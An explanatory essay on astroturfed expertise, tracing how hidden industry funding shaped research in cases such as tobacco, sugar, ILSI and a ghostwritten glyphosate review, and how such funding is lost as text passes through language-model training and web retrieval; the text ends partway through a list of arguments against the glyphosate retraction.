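# Astroturfed expertise and how language models should weigh sources with hidden funding

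## What astroturfed expertise is and how it reaches a language model

Astroturfed expertise is research or expert opinion that its producers present as independent while concealing who paid for it. The name comes from astroturfing, which means hiding a campaign's sponsors so that it looks like the unprompted work of ordinary citizens. AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass, and US senator Lloyd Bentsen contrasted it with grassroots politics in 1985, after insurance interests had flooded his office with letters. Astroturfed expertise imitates the judgment of people who know a subject, such as scientists writing a review article or the staff of a policy institute. Language models learn from these articles and reports in training, find more of them when they search the web, and pass on their claims to people who may never read the originals.

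Americans for Common Cents, a group that campaigned to keep the US penny, is an everyday example. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that the group's sponsor was Jarden, a zinc producer whose business included coin blanks. A press release claiming wide support for the penny left this out. Over the years, the New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and CNN left it out too. The group's witness before a congressional committee named Jarden, but on a separate disclosure form. A reader who knew about the sponsorship would have read the press release differently, even though the sponsorship doesn't make the case for the penny wrong.

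### Terms

A front group is an organisation that appears independent and does not make plain that an interested party set it up or pays most of its costs. Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues (2009), in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, define ghostwriting as a substantial contribution to a manuscript "without attribution or disclosure". A professional writer is therefore not a ghostwriter if the authors thank them by name and explain their role. In medicine, ghostwriting often occurs alongside guest authorship, which *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* describes as academics putting their names to a study without meeting the criteria for authorship.

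A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias someone's judgment on the question at hand. The US National Academy of Medicine, quoted by Harvard's The Nutrition Source, defines it as circumstances that "create a risk" of undue influence. The term describes a person's situation, so someone with a conflict of interest may still judge well.

Disclosure is a public statement of who paid for a work or what stakes its authors have. Many medical journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* separates funding statements from declarations of authors' other ties. The funding statement covers only direct support for the work, while the declaration covers consultancies, shares, patents, paid testimony and other relationships. An article can therefore carry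 an accurate funding statement that names no company while its author earns consulting fees from one.

Groups hide their funding to different degrees. The Tobacco Institute was highly deceptive, according to SourceWatch's *Industry-funded organizations*, but it never hid that it represented cigarette makers. The Global Climate Coalition was open about its oil and coal money but chose a name that suggested something else. *Front Groups*, a Tobacco Tactics page by University of Bath researchers, describes the British smokers' group Forest, which claims to act independently but gets most of its money from the tobacco industry. It also describes the European Science and Environment Forum, which said it accepted funding only from charities while it took considerable sums from tobacco companies.

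Hiding the money is a separate act from slanting the science. In *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) reviewed 68 publications on eight industries and sorted what they found into 19 strategies for influencing science, one of which is concealing the industry's involvement. A company can pursue several of the others under its own name, such as paying for research on safe topics or attacking the methods of unwelcome studies.

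### Funded, biased and false claims

People often confuse funded, biased and false claims. A claim is funded if someone paid for the work behind it, and the funders that matter here are those with a stake in the answer. It is biased if its producers chose, framed or interpreted the evidence in a way that favors one conclusion. It is false if it does not match the facts.

Funding often comes without bias. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt, 2024) cites surveys of randomised trials in which industry-funded trials did as well as others at concealing who would get which treatment and at following up patients, and better at blinding. Companies can afford close supervision, and they expect regulators to scrutinise the results. Still, industry trials report favourable findings more often. Lima and colleagues attribute this to problems that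 the usual quality checklists do not cover: comparison with a placebo when a proven treatment exists, over-optimistic interpretation of the results, and unpublished trials. The Catalog of Bias entry *Industry Sponsorship bias* lists a related technique, posing a research question so that "the answer is true but misleading".

Bias can arise even when every finding is genuine. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) showed this with a computer model of a method that the tobacco industry's research committee used in the 1950s. Simulated scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. They run small studies, share the results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Simulated policy makers hear from some of these scientists and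 also from a propagandist, who passes on only the real results that favour the old treatment. Some studies will favour it by chance. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of studies will record fewer than five successes. Under many settings, the scientists concluded that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that the old one was, although nobody had faked or withheld a result. The policy makers were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists. The model does assume that they are naive, since they make no allowance for the propagandist's selection and can count the same study twice.

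Reutlinger (2020) argues that sponsor-biased research is faulty because it makes false claims about how strongly the data support a hypothesis. On this account, the hypothesis itself may be true, since a company with a good drug also has a motive to overstate the evidence for it. The account fits selective sharing badly, because the bias there comes from which results policy makers see, and none of the scientists in the model overstates anything.

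The distinction affects source weight, which is how far a claim from a given source should move a language model's answer. A system that treated every industry-funded claim as false would discard well-run trials, but checking each claim only for accuracy would let through everything the propagandist in the simulation sent.

### The training route

A source can reach a model's answers through training or through retrieval, the step in which a search system fetches documents to answer a question. In training, developers collect a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts that text well. The model learns from the wording of each text, but mostly without information about where the text came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, note that models process all this text as equivalent samples,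 whether it comes from a biography or a joke page. Many training collections include web addresses, but developers do not normally show them to the model.

Leaving the source out of training text is a convention, and Gao and colleagues tried dropping it. They put each document's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the finished model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary one's average score on ten tests while using 33% less data. Scrambled addresses worked too, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from grouping documents by source. Models can also learn which named source to trust. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on contradictory descriptions from two outlets, together with examples that agreed more often with one of them, and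 the models learned to repeat the more reliable outlet's version. But a domain name does not identify a funder, so any reputation a model learns for a front group attaches to the group and not to whoever funds it.

Tracing a language model's answer to its source is hard even under favourable conditions. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to help write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented things, trained nine small open models on them and tried to find the article behind each answer. The best of eleven standard search methods placed a correct article in its top ten 37% of the time, averaged over plain and deliberately disguised questions. A ranking method trained for the purpose reached 52%. Commercial training collections are many orders of magnitude larger than the one in this test.

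Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, had more success with a coarser target. They trained models to name the dataset behind an answer, and the models chose correctly among five datasets more than 95% of the time on average. But a dataset may hold millions of documents, and its tag doesn't show who paid for any of them. A developer who wants a model to consider funding when it uses what it learned in training has to leave out or label documents before or during training.

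### The retrieval route

Retrieval gives the system the page and its address when it answers, both of which are lost in training. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) outlines the usual sequence, in which the system rewrites the question, fetches candidate documents, reorders them and composes an answer with citations. The table splits this sequence into six steps and marks where the system could apply a source weight.

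| Step | What the system does | Where a source weight could act |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into one or more searches | Add a search for who runs or funds a source |
| Fetching | Collects candidate pages | Leave out some sites, or bring in independent ones |
| Reranking | Puts the candidates in a new order | Move a page up or down according to its source |
| Reading | Passes selected text to the model | Attach what is known about the funder |
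| Writing | Composes the answer | State a claim more or less firmly, or name its sponsor |
| Citing | Links statements to pages | Mark the interest beside the link |

Real systems search repeatedly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the traffic behind ChatGPT's web searches between March and July 2026. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT ran about 1.5 searches per answer and never used the user's exact words. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, it ran nearly 12, over about three rounds. More than half of the searches in the later rounds were restricted to a named website, so ChatGPT had already made some choice of source before those searches returned any pages. Rewriting a question can also change its subject. Google, which calls issuing several related searches at once "query fan-out", gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn that leads to a search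 for the best herbicides. Pages from companies that sell herbicides are likely to rank well in that search.

Which pages a model cites depends heavily on which pages its search retrieves. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about US home internet to three AI search services every day for 90 days and later replayed them to observe the searches. Every page that ChatGPT cited was one its own search had retrieved. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, and the properties of the page explained 2.8%. If a model weighs sources only when wording its answer, retrieval has already limited which pages it can cite. It would also be better to weigh publishers than individual pages. Jiang and colleagues found that 44.5% of the addresses GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved for a question appeared in only one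 of twenty runs, while the set of websites was steadier.

Search results contain little information about a page's origin. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool*, each result has an address, a title, encrypted content and the page's age, but no field for a funder. Reranking systems have to work with results like these. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a system that ranks only by similarity of meaning cannot tell a clinical guideline from an AI-generated post on the same topic. It proposes adding a source reliability score to the ranking formula, but its test against planted documents assumed that labels already identified the low-credibility ones by type. A front group's report would be labelled as coming from a policy institute, so the score would need other evidence to catch it.

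Information about funding can be lost at the reading step, even when the publisher disclosed it. The extracts that Jiang and colleagues recorded were mostly short. With GPT-5.5 Instant, about 17% of the extracts from cited pages were 500 characters or longer. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude write and run code that filters the results, so that only the relevant parts enter the model's context, the text it works from. A funding statement at the end of an article is seldom relevant to the user's question, so such a filter may well remove it.

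Training and retrieval also combine when the model writes its answer. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT put brands familiar from training into its searches, and that 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. Weighting retrieved pages does not affect those mentions.

### What the reader can still check

Older safeguards assume that a reader has the document. ICMJE requires authors to disclose their ties so that readers can judge for themselves whether those ties matter. Lima and colleagues advise readers to study a trial's methods and results, watch for weak comparisons and be wary of the authors' interpretation. Someone who asks a chatbot gets a fluent summary that can combine sentences from a sponsored review and an independent one in the same tone. The system now has to check who is behind a claim, because most readers will not get that check otherwise.

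Links to sources help a careful user less than they seem to. In Chen and Koudas' collection, which used small models through the companies' programming interfaces, 31% of ChatGPT's answers and 96% of Perplexity's had no citation. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes from earlier research that a link may not support the sentence beside it. When the source is a front group, the link leads to the group's own page, which is unlikely to name the sponsor.

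## How hidden money produces apparently independent experts

A front group can name everyone who pays it without naming the original funder if the money came through another body. Funding laundering means passing money through intermediaries so that the original funder is not visibly connected to the final author or institute. In a full chain, a company with a stake in some question hires a public relations or law firm, the firm helps to set up an intermediary body, and the body pays an institute or an academic. The academic publishes, and journalists and officials cite the publication. Few real chains have every link. In the 1960s, for example, the US sugar trade paid its Harvard reviewers directly. The table lists what each link hides and which records may reveal it.

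| Link | Hidden fact | Who does not know it | Trace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its reason for paying | Scientists, officials, customers | Internal memos, plans and budgets |
| Public relations or law firm | Its part in planning the campaign | Journalists and other scientists | Client letters and invoices, which a law firm can often keep from a court |
| Intermediary body | Who pays for it and what they expect | The public, and sometimes its own grantees | Tax filings, funding agreements, minutes |
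| Institute or academic | The payment and any instructions with it | Editors and colleagues | Letters, emails, grant lists |
| Publication | The sponsor, or the company behind the sponsor | Readers and later reviewers | Funding statements, and the sponsor's own list of what it funded |
| Press and policy | Any of the above | Voters, officials, people using search | Event programmes, records of press calls, citations |

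### The company and its advisers

The best-documented case began in December 1953, after medical journals had published evidence that cigarettes were dangerous. The Disinformation Chronicle's *Transparency and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Science and Medicine* describes how the heads of the leading US tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with John W. Hill, president of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, and in 1954 they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. They planned to fund research and amplify sceptics so that the link between smoking and disease would look controversial. The companies hid this purpose, although the committee's original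 name made clear that the tobacco industry was funding it.

Law firms offered extra secrecy, because courts generally protect what clients and lawyers tell each other. According to Legg and colleagues, for example, Covington and Burling covertly recruited scientists who went on to dispute the effects of passive smoking. Lawyers also influenced which records would exist, by advising British American Tobacco not to carry out research in countries where they thought the courts would help plaintiffs, including Canada, Germany and Brazil.

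Advisers carried methods from one industry to another. In 1954 the tobacco committee recruited Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body formed in 1943 (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015, *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*). The sugar trade took advice from the public relations firm Ruder and Finn, which gave it a report in 1971. *In defense of sugar* traces the steps from that report to *Sugar in the Diet of Man*, a purportedly independent series that the trade published in 1975. Large agencies have many clients, so finding the same agency in two campaigns is a reason to look further but doesn't prove concealment.

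### Intermediary bodies

In the 1980s Philip Morris and other tobacco companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research, which paid for favourable projects on indoor air pollution while the industry was disputing the harm from passive smoking. In 1993 Philip Morris and the public relations firm APCO created The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. It focused on the quality of the science behind regulation, so an outsider had no reason to connect it with cigarettes.

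A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute, and a 2006 court ruling barred US tobacco companies from rebuilding them, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* records. That litigation did not cover Philip Morris International, which in September 2017 launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, a grant-making body that described itself as independent, and pledged it nearly a billion dollars. For *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) followed the foundation for four years and collected more than 700 items, most of them public, such as tax returns, grant lists and press releases.

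The Foundation published its funding agreement with the company, so anyone could compare versions. The 2018 version made the money conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction", which covers products such as e-cigarettes, and said the Foundation was free from the company's influence. The 2020 version said it was free from "improper influence" and added that it could exchange information with the company. Legg and colleagues think this suggests that the company was exerting influence and reserved the right to do so. The wording is better evidence that the company reserved the right to exert influence than that it was already doing so.

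The funding was better hidden further down the chain. One major grantee launched several smaller organisations that presented themselves as experts on tobacco science and policy, and none of them mentioned the Foundation or Philip Morris International on its website. A reader would have had to trace their funding back through the grantee to find its source.

The Foundation maintained that the company's money had no effect on its research, and its then president argued that nobody should shun a study just because of who paid for it. Legg and colleagues don't claim that anyone at the Foundation meant to serve the company. Their method also has a weakness, because they started from a list of known industry strategies, which two of them had helped draw up, and looked for matches. One of those strategies is to produce research suggesting that regulation is undesirable, and a scientist who sincerely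 prefers e-cigarettes to bans might do that without being paid. The missing disclosures are firmer evidence because they don't depend on anyone's view of e-cigarettes.

The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a network of nutrition and food-safety bodies, also says openly that industry funds it, but critics dispute its account of how it behaves. Alex Malaspina, a Coca-Cola vice president, founded ILSI in 1978 and led it until 2001. Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019), in *Are industry-funded charities promoting "advocacy-led studies" or "evidence-based science"?*, read 17,163 pages that a consumer group, U.S. Right to Know, had obtained through five freedom-of-information requests. In one email, Malaspina called new US dietary guidelines "a real disaster" and urged a strong defence. ILSI's executive director, Suzanne Harris, was among the recipients, but that is weak evidence of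 what she or ILSI did. In another email, which is stronger evidence, Malaspina reported that ILSI was suspending its Mexican branch because the branch had sponsored a conference that discussed taxes on soft drinks.

Harris had written earlier that ILSI had no "hidden agenda" and worked for the public good, not for the commercial interests of its members. ILSI also states that none of its branches lobbies, and it has disputed the findings about its service to Coca-Cola. One of the researchers, Gary Ruskin, works for U.S. Right to Know, so the study also involves an interested party, but the researchers put the documents online for others to check. Mars, the confectionery maker, also objected to ILSI's work, and its objection is harder to attribute to campaigners. It announced that it would leave ILSI because it did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies".

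### The academic

*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) reconstructs a sponsor's dealings with scientists from internal documents of the Sugar Research Foundation. In 1964 the Foundation's research director, John Hickson, proposed a programme to counter "negative attitudes towards sugar", partly by funding research. In July 1965 he agreed to pay two Harvard nutritionists, Mark Hegsted and Robert McGandy, $6,500 (about $48,000 in 2016 dollars) for a review of papers that had found some special danger in sugar.

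Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* describes the correspondence between Hickson and Hegsted. Hickson sent at least five articles that threatened the industry and told Hegsted which claims he wanted the review to address. In April 1966 Hegsted explained that the review was delayed because a group in Iowa kept publishing new evidence against sugar, and each paper meant rewriting a section "in rebuttal". Hickson received drafts and called the last one "quite what we had in mind", though no letter shows that he edited them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in two parts in 1967. It concluded that cutting fat and cholesterol was the only dietary change that could prevent coronary heart disease. The review disclosed other industry funding but left out the sugar money.

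These letters show that the Foundation set the objective and that readers were not told. They don't settle whether the money changed the conclusion. Glantz argues that the reviewers dismissed whole classes of evidence against sugar while holding the studies against fat to a lower standard. Walter Willett, a Harvard nutritionist who knew Hegsted, doubts that funding swayed him, but allows that the relationship could have caused a subtle, even unconscious, bias. Willett thinks the evidence against fat was much stronger at the time than the evidence against sugar.

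The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer reject the idea of a sugar conspiracy. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises their case. Hegsted's group had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study and disliked the result. The sugar trade heard about the study and then offered money for a review. Food companies funded researchers on both sides of the debate, and journals did not yet require disclosure; the *New England Journal* introduced its rule in 1984.

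If Johns and Oppenheimer are right, the Foundation didn't need to change anyone's mind, because it could pick reviewers whose findings already suited it. In that case Hegsted didn't sell his opinion, but readers in 1967 still had no way to know that an interested party had chosen the reviewer. If they had known, they would have treated the review as the best case for one side. The Sugar Association, the Foundation's successor, accepted in 2016 that the Foundation should have been more open about its research. It also maintained that sugar has no unique role in heart disease.

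### Publication

Readers of a published article see the authors' names, their affiliations and perhaps a funding statement, but not the letters and drafts behind it. In the 1980s British American Tobacco ghostwrote reports on advertising bans that the International Advertising Association issued with the academic J. J. Boddewyn. According to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, the 1983 and 1986 reports did not disclose Boddewyn's ties to the industry. In 1989 Boddewyn wrote in a journal article, "I am biased", citing paid work as an expert witness for tobacco companies. People who find only the earlier reports will not see that admission. The same problem arose with a 2000 review of the weedkiller glyphosate that Monsanto's staff had secretly helped to write.

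A funding statement can also name an intermediary but omit the company that funds it. Legg and colleagues found articles that named the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World but not Philip Morris International. Several other articles did not clearly state when published that the Foundation had funded them, although the Foundation listed them among its own publications. Comparing the articles' funding statements with the Foundation's list was enough to reveal the omissions.

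Literature reviews can make the sponsor even harder to find. A Foundation-funded review of e-cigarettes and respiratory health drew on studies paid for by at least five tobacco companies or their subsidiaries. The review did not disclose this, so readers could find out only by checking the funding statements in the cited studies. Someone reading an answer based on the review would have to trace it to the review, and then to those studies.

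Journal editors can also have undisclosed links to a funder. In 2020 the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* ran nine papers on the international tobacco control treaty, all by the Foundation's grantees or staff. The editor-in-chief and the guest editor both had financial links to the Foundation, which the journal did not declare. The publisher attached an expression of concern to all nine papers in February 2021. Legg and colleagues say it is unclear whether the links improperly affected publication. Ruder Finn, by then working for the Foundation, had earlier asked another journal to let the Foundation's president choose the contributors to a special issue. That attempt failed when the journal's managing editor learned about the tobacco connection.

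Publishing the same result repeatedly can make one study look like several. Legg and colleagues' earlier review of industry methods mentions a trial of the antipsychotic Risperdal that appeared in six journals under different authors' names. A search system that counted those articles as six independent sources would overstate the evidence even if every figure in them were correct.

### Press and policy

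The International Food Information Council (IFIC), a US body with an educational foundation, worked mainly on the next step, communication. Malaspina described it as "kind of a sister entity" to ILSI, which produced the scientific facts that IFIC passed to the media and the public. Steele, Sarcevic and colleagues (2022) examined 75 documents about IFIC in *Confronting potential food industry 'front groups'*. Draft tax forms list PepsiCo, Mars, Kraft, Monsanto and Coca-Cola among its past contributors.

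After a US government advisory committee reported on the national dietary guidelines in 2015, the International Food Information Council (IFIC) held a conference call about the report. Six former committee members took part, and more than 40 journalists joined, including some from the Associated Press and Politico. IFIC also compiled a list of more than 20 experts who would answer press enquiries on subjects such as added sugar and the sweetener aspartame. The speakers' credentials were genuine, but a journalist could miss that makers of sweetened drinks had helped to fund the organisation that selected them.

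IFIC states that it does not represent any company, industry, product or brand. Steele and colleagues reply that a few clear cases of industry influence are enough to refute this, just as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Such cases can refute a claim of perfect neutrality, but they can't establish how much of IFIC's output is slanted. Steele and colleagues did not assess the quality of that output, and they found only one email that bore directly on influencing policymakers.

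The ILSI emails contain more evidence of attempts to influence policy. Malaspina asked Barbara Bowman, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, how to open a conversation with the World Health Organization, whose director-general was critical of sugary drinks. Bowman offered advice, and resigned after the emails became public. The effort did not restore ILSI's standing with the WHO, whose executive board had decided in January 2015 to end official relations with it.

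ILSI had more success influencing the rules of research. Its North American branch began work in 2007 on principles for handling conflicts of interest. *Beyond nutrition and physical activity* (Mialon, Ho and colleagues, 2021) counted eight resulting papers, which other publications had cited 364 times by November 2020. Of the 63 authors, 24 worked in the food industry. The papers disclosed this, but a citation to one of them does not normally name the authors' employers. In February 2021 the branch became the Institute for the Advancement of Food and Nutrition Sciences, so a search for the new name may miss criticism published under the old one.

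### Influence without a false statement

In their Science for Profit Model, Legg and colleagues sort the 19 strategies into five groups according to what a company is trying to influence:

- which research scientists carry out and publish;
- how people interpret the results;
- how widely favourable science circulates;
- what rules govern the use of science in policy;
- how far people trust the industry and its scientific claims.

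They found companies paying for "safe" research and suppressing unfavourable results in all eight industries. They found concealment in seven, the exception being gambling.

A company can do much of this without saying anything untrue by funding "safe" research, which may use sound methods but addresses a question whose answer cannot hurt the sponsor. When independent studies began to link smoking with cancer, tobacco companies funded work on other possible causes, including hormones and "nervous tension". Alcohol companies have paid for studies of alcohol education programmes, which do not threaten sales as restrictions would. Each study may be accurate, but someone who surveys the field will find plenty of work on those topics and less on the product.

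Selective publication means withholding unfavourable findings. In the late 1960s the Sugar Research Foundation funded Project 259, an animal study of sugar's effects on the heart. UCSF's *Sugar Industry Suppressed Evidence of Health Risks of Sucrose* (2017) reports that the Foundation ended the study without publishing it once the results suggested possible links with heart disease and bladder cancer. The Sugar Association (2017) called this account "a collection of speculations and assumptions" by researchers funded by known critics of the industry, and said the study had stopped because it was late and over budget during a reorganisation. Philip Morris's conduct is harder to explain innocently. When its own experiments on nicotine addiction in rats gave unwelcome results, it ordered the lead scientist to close the laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish.

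Demands for more proof can sound like scientific caution. In the 1990s the tobacco industry campaigned for regulators to disregard any exposure that did not more than double the risk of disease (a relative risk of two or less). The relative risks from second-hand smoke are about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease. If 1,000 of every 100,000 unexposed people died of heart disease over some period, a relative risk of 1.3 would mean 1,300 deaths among 100,000 exposed people. Regulators following the proposed rule would have disregarded the extra 300.

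Scientists have honest reasons to be wary of small relative risks, which can arise from other differences between the groups. Better studies can rule those differences out, but no number of studies could have satisfied the industry's rule, because the true risk was below the threshold. The European Union did not adopt the rule.

A company also gains from delay, even if it eventually loses the argument. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a Philip Morris strategy called "sand in the gears", which delayed the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke for two and a half years, until December 1992.

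### How the record came to light

Very little of this was disclosed voluntarily. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first study of internal tobacco documents to 1995, 41 years after the companies founded their research committee. Whistleblowers and lawsuits had made those documents public. The public didn't learn of the sugar payment for about half a century, until Cristin Kearns, a dentist turned researcher, searched the boxes of letters that Hegsted had left in a Harvard library. Freedom-of-information requests uncovered ILSI's emails within a few years.

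These routes give a distorted picture of which industries hide their influence. Legg and colleagues found all 19 strategies in tobacco and 18 in chemicals, but 12 in mining and other extractive industries and 10 in gambling. They warn that an industry may have used a strategy even if they found no evidence of it, because lawsuits had opened the files of the tobacco and chemical industries but not of the others. Steele and colleagues studied IFIC using an archive at the University of California, San Francisco. In October 2019, about 91,000 of its nearly 15 million documents, or 0.6%, concerned food.

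Freedom-of-information requests reach public bodies but not private universities or companies. For the ILSI study, U.S. Right to Know chose people who had openly taken money from food and drink companies, so it was less likely to include anyone who had hidden such payments. Companies that kept few records, as their lawyers sometimes advised, are missing from every archive. Corporate cases may still dominate the evidence because they really are more common. The European Environment Agency points out that sponsoring, publishing and attacking research is expensive, and that companies are more likely than public health groups to have the money.

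The sample is also skewed towards the worst material. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that the most troubling documents were probably the most likely to enter the archive, and that an email may be part of a longer exchange. Nobody can therefore work out from the known cases what share of industry-funded institutes conceal a sponsor, and researchers have to compare funded and unfunded studies to measure the effect of funding on findings. Monitoring an organisation while it operates avoids some of these problems. Researchers who tracked the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World found missing disclosures within four years, mostly from public records, but noted that these records were unlikely to reveal anything covert.

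## How a ghostwritten review kept its authority: glyphosate, 2000 to 2026

In April 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review of the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. They concluded that under present and expected conditions of use Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Emails in court documents that became public in 2017 indicated that employees of Monsanto, Roundup's maker, had written much of the text. Scientists and officials kept citing the review, mostly without mentioning Monsanto's apparent role, and the journal retracted it only in late 2025.

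### What readers could see from the start

Williams was a pathologist at New York Medical College, Kroes a toxicologist at the University of Utrecht, and Munro a toxicologist at a Canadian firm, Cantox Health Sciences International. In their acknowledgments, they thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and for "many other discussions", and named "key personnel at Monsanto who provided scientific support" (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). They disclosed no funding or conflicts of interest there, according to Nestle's *Better late than never* (2025).

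Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, argues that the acknowledgments were sufficient disclosure and that Monsanto's part "did not rise to the level of authorship". In a statement quoted in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*, it cited the European Food Safety Authority, which wrote in 2017 that its experts were "under no illusion" about the authors' links to Monsanto, because the paper acknowledged that Monsanto had supplied unpublished studies.

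But a reader could know that Monsanto supplied studies without knowing who wrote the text. Officials elsewhere took the review as the judgment of its listed authors. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service cited it when answering a question about cancer, and added that such reviews by "highly qualified professional toxicologists" were among the most credible sources available.

### What the emails revealed

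In 2015 Monsanto was preparing for an assessment of glyphosate by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. The Monsanto executive William Heydens proposed in an email that the company ghostwrite a paper, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. Monsanto would save money "by us doing the writing", he wrote, and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way. The email became public in 2017 through a lawsuit by people who blamed Roundup for their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

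Heydens was recalling an arrangement from 15 years earlier, but other emails support his account. Employees praised one another for work on the manuscript, including "writing" it. In 2001 a Monsanto scientist asked whether the team behind the paper could have Roundup polo shirts, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*.

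New York Medical College looked into the matter in 2017 and found "no evidence" that Williams had broken its rule against ghostwritten papers. Christopher Borgert, a consultant who has worked for Monsanto and Bayer, defends the review in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026). He would expect company staff to give authors written summaries of the company's studies, and he thinks there is a limited number of ways to describe a study. But when asked to assume that Heydens's description was accurate, Borgert said the Monsanto scientists "probably should have been authors" even by the standards of the time. He still would not call it ghostwriting, because the acknowledgments named them. Under the definition that Gøtzsche and colleagues use, a paper is still ghostwritten if it names the helpers but doesn't say that they wrote the text.

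### How the review spread without its origin

In *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025), Alexander Kaurov of Victoria University of Wellington and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced the review's later use in academic papers, government documents and Wikipedia, and checked whether the texts that cited it acknowledged its origin. They used AI to process the text because there was too much for two people to read. Neither is a toxicologist, and Kaurov told AgFunderNews that they were studying ghostwriting and that the review was "just a random paper".

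The review ranked in the top 0.1% of academic literature on glyphosate by citations. Web of Science, a citation index, listed 614 citations, while the toxicologist Ian Shaw put the number at 1,311. *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, the researchers' summary in Undark, reports that "the vast majority" of citing papers did not acknowledge that it was ghostwritten, but gives no percentage. The researchers found the same pattern in policy documents, and it continued after 2017. In 2024, for example, Health New Zealand cited the review in a guideline as support for glyphosate's low acute toxicity.

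A citation doesn't show that a decision depended on the paper. Health New Zealand cited the paper on a matter other than cancer, and EFSA counted it as one of two disputed papers among about 700 references on toxicology in mammals. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, the environmental scientist Melanie Kah judges its effect on current decisions minimal, because regulators have hundreds of experimental studies. Shaw infers that the paper influenced a 2016 review for New Zealand's environmental regulator. That review cited the paper and reached a similar conclusion, but the reviewer might have reached it anyway. The citation study is stronger evidence that people who cited the paper didn't mention its origin than that the paper changed policy.

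Several Wikipedia editors tried to add that the review was ghostwritten to articles about Roundup and glyphosate-based herbicides. Kaurov and Oreskes went through the edit histories and found that higher-level editors had systematically kept these notes out. Editors who wanted to keep the review argued that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it. In 2018 one frustrated editor asked why they insisted on citing it when "more authoritative sources" existed.

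The editors took the lack of a retraction as a sign that the paper was sound. But Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that he had received no complaint before 2025. Kaurov suggested that everyone had expected someone else to ask for a retraction. Until someone did, the paper's formal status did not reflect the emails.

Language models are also commonly trained on Wikipedia, so they could pick up the omission. Kaurov warned that models inherit Wikipedia's biases and that nobody knows how long a correction takes to reach them. The study did not test any model's answers.

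### The retraction and the campaign to reverse it

Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. The editors investigated for a month, and the retraction notice appeared in November. Van den Berg wrote in the notice that the conclusions about cancer rested solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed by 1999. He added that Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write the text without being credited as authors, and that the listed authors "may have received" undisclosed payment. He had therefore lost confidence in the results.

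In July 2026, Borgert and 65 co-authors called for a reversal. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, make five main arguments:

- The notice identifies no scientific error or fraud, and critics should have published a rebuttal instead.
- The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not share them, and the review disclosed this limit.
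- Later reviewers who had all the data reached similar conclusions.
- New York Medical College and EFSA had already considered the ghostwriting claims.
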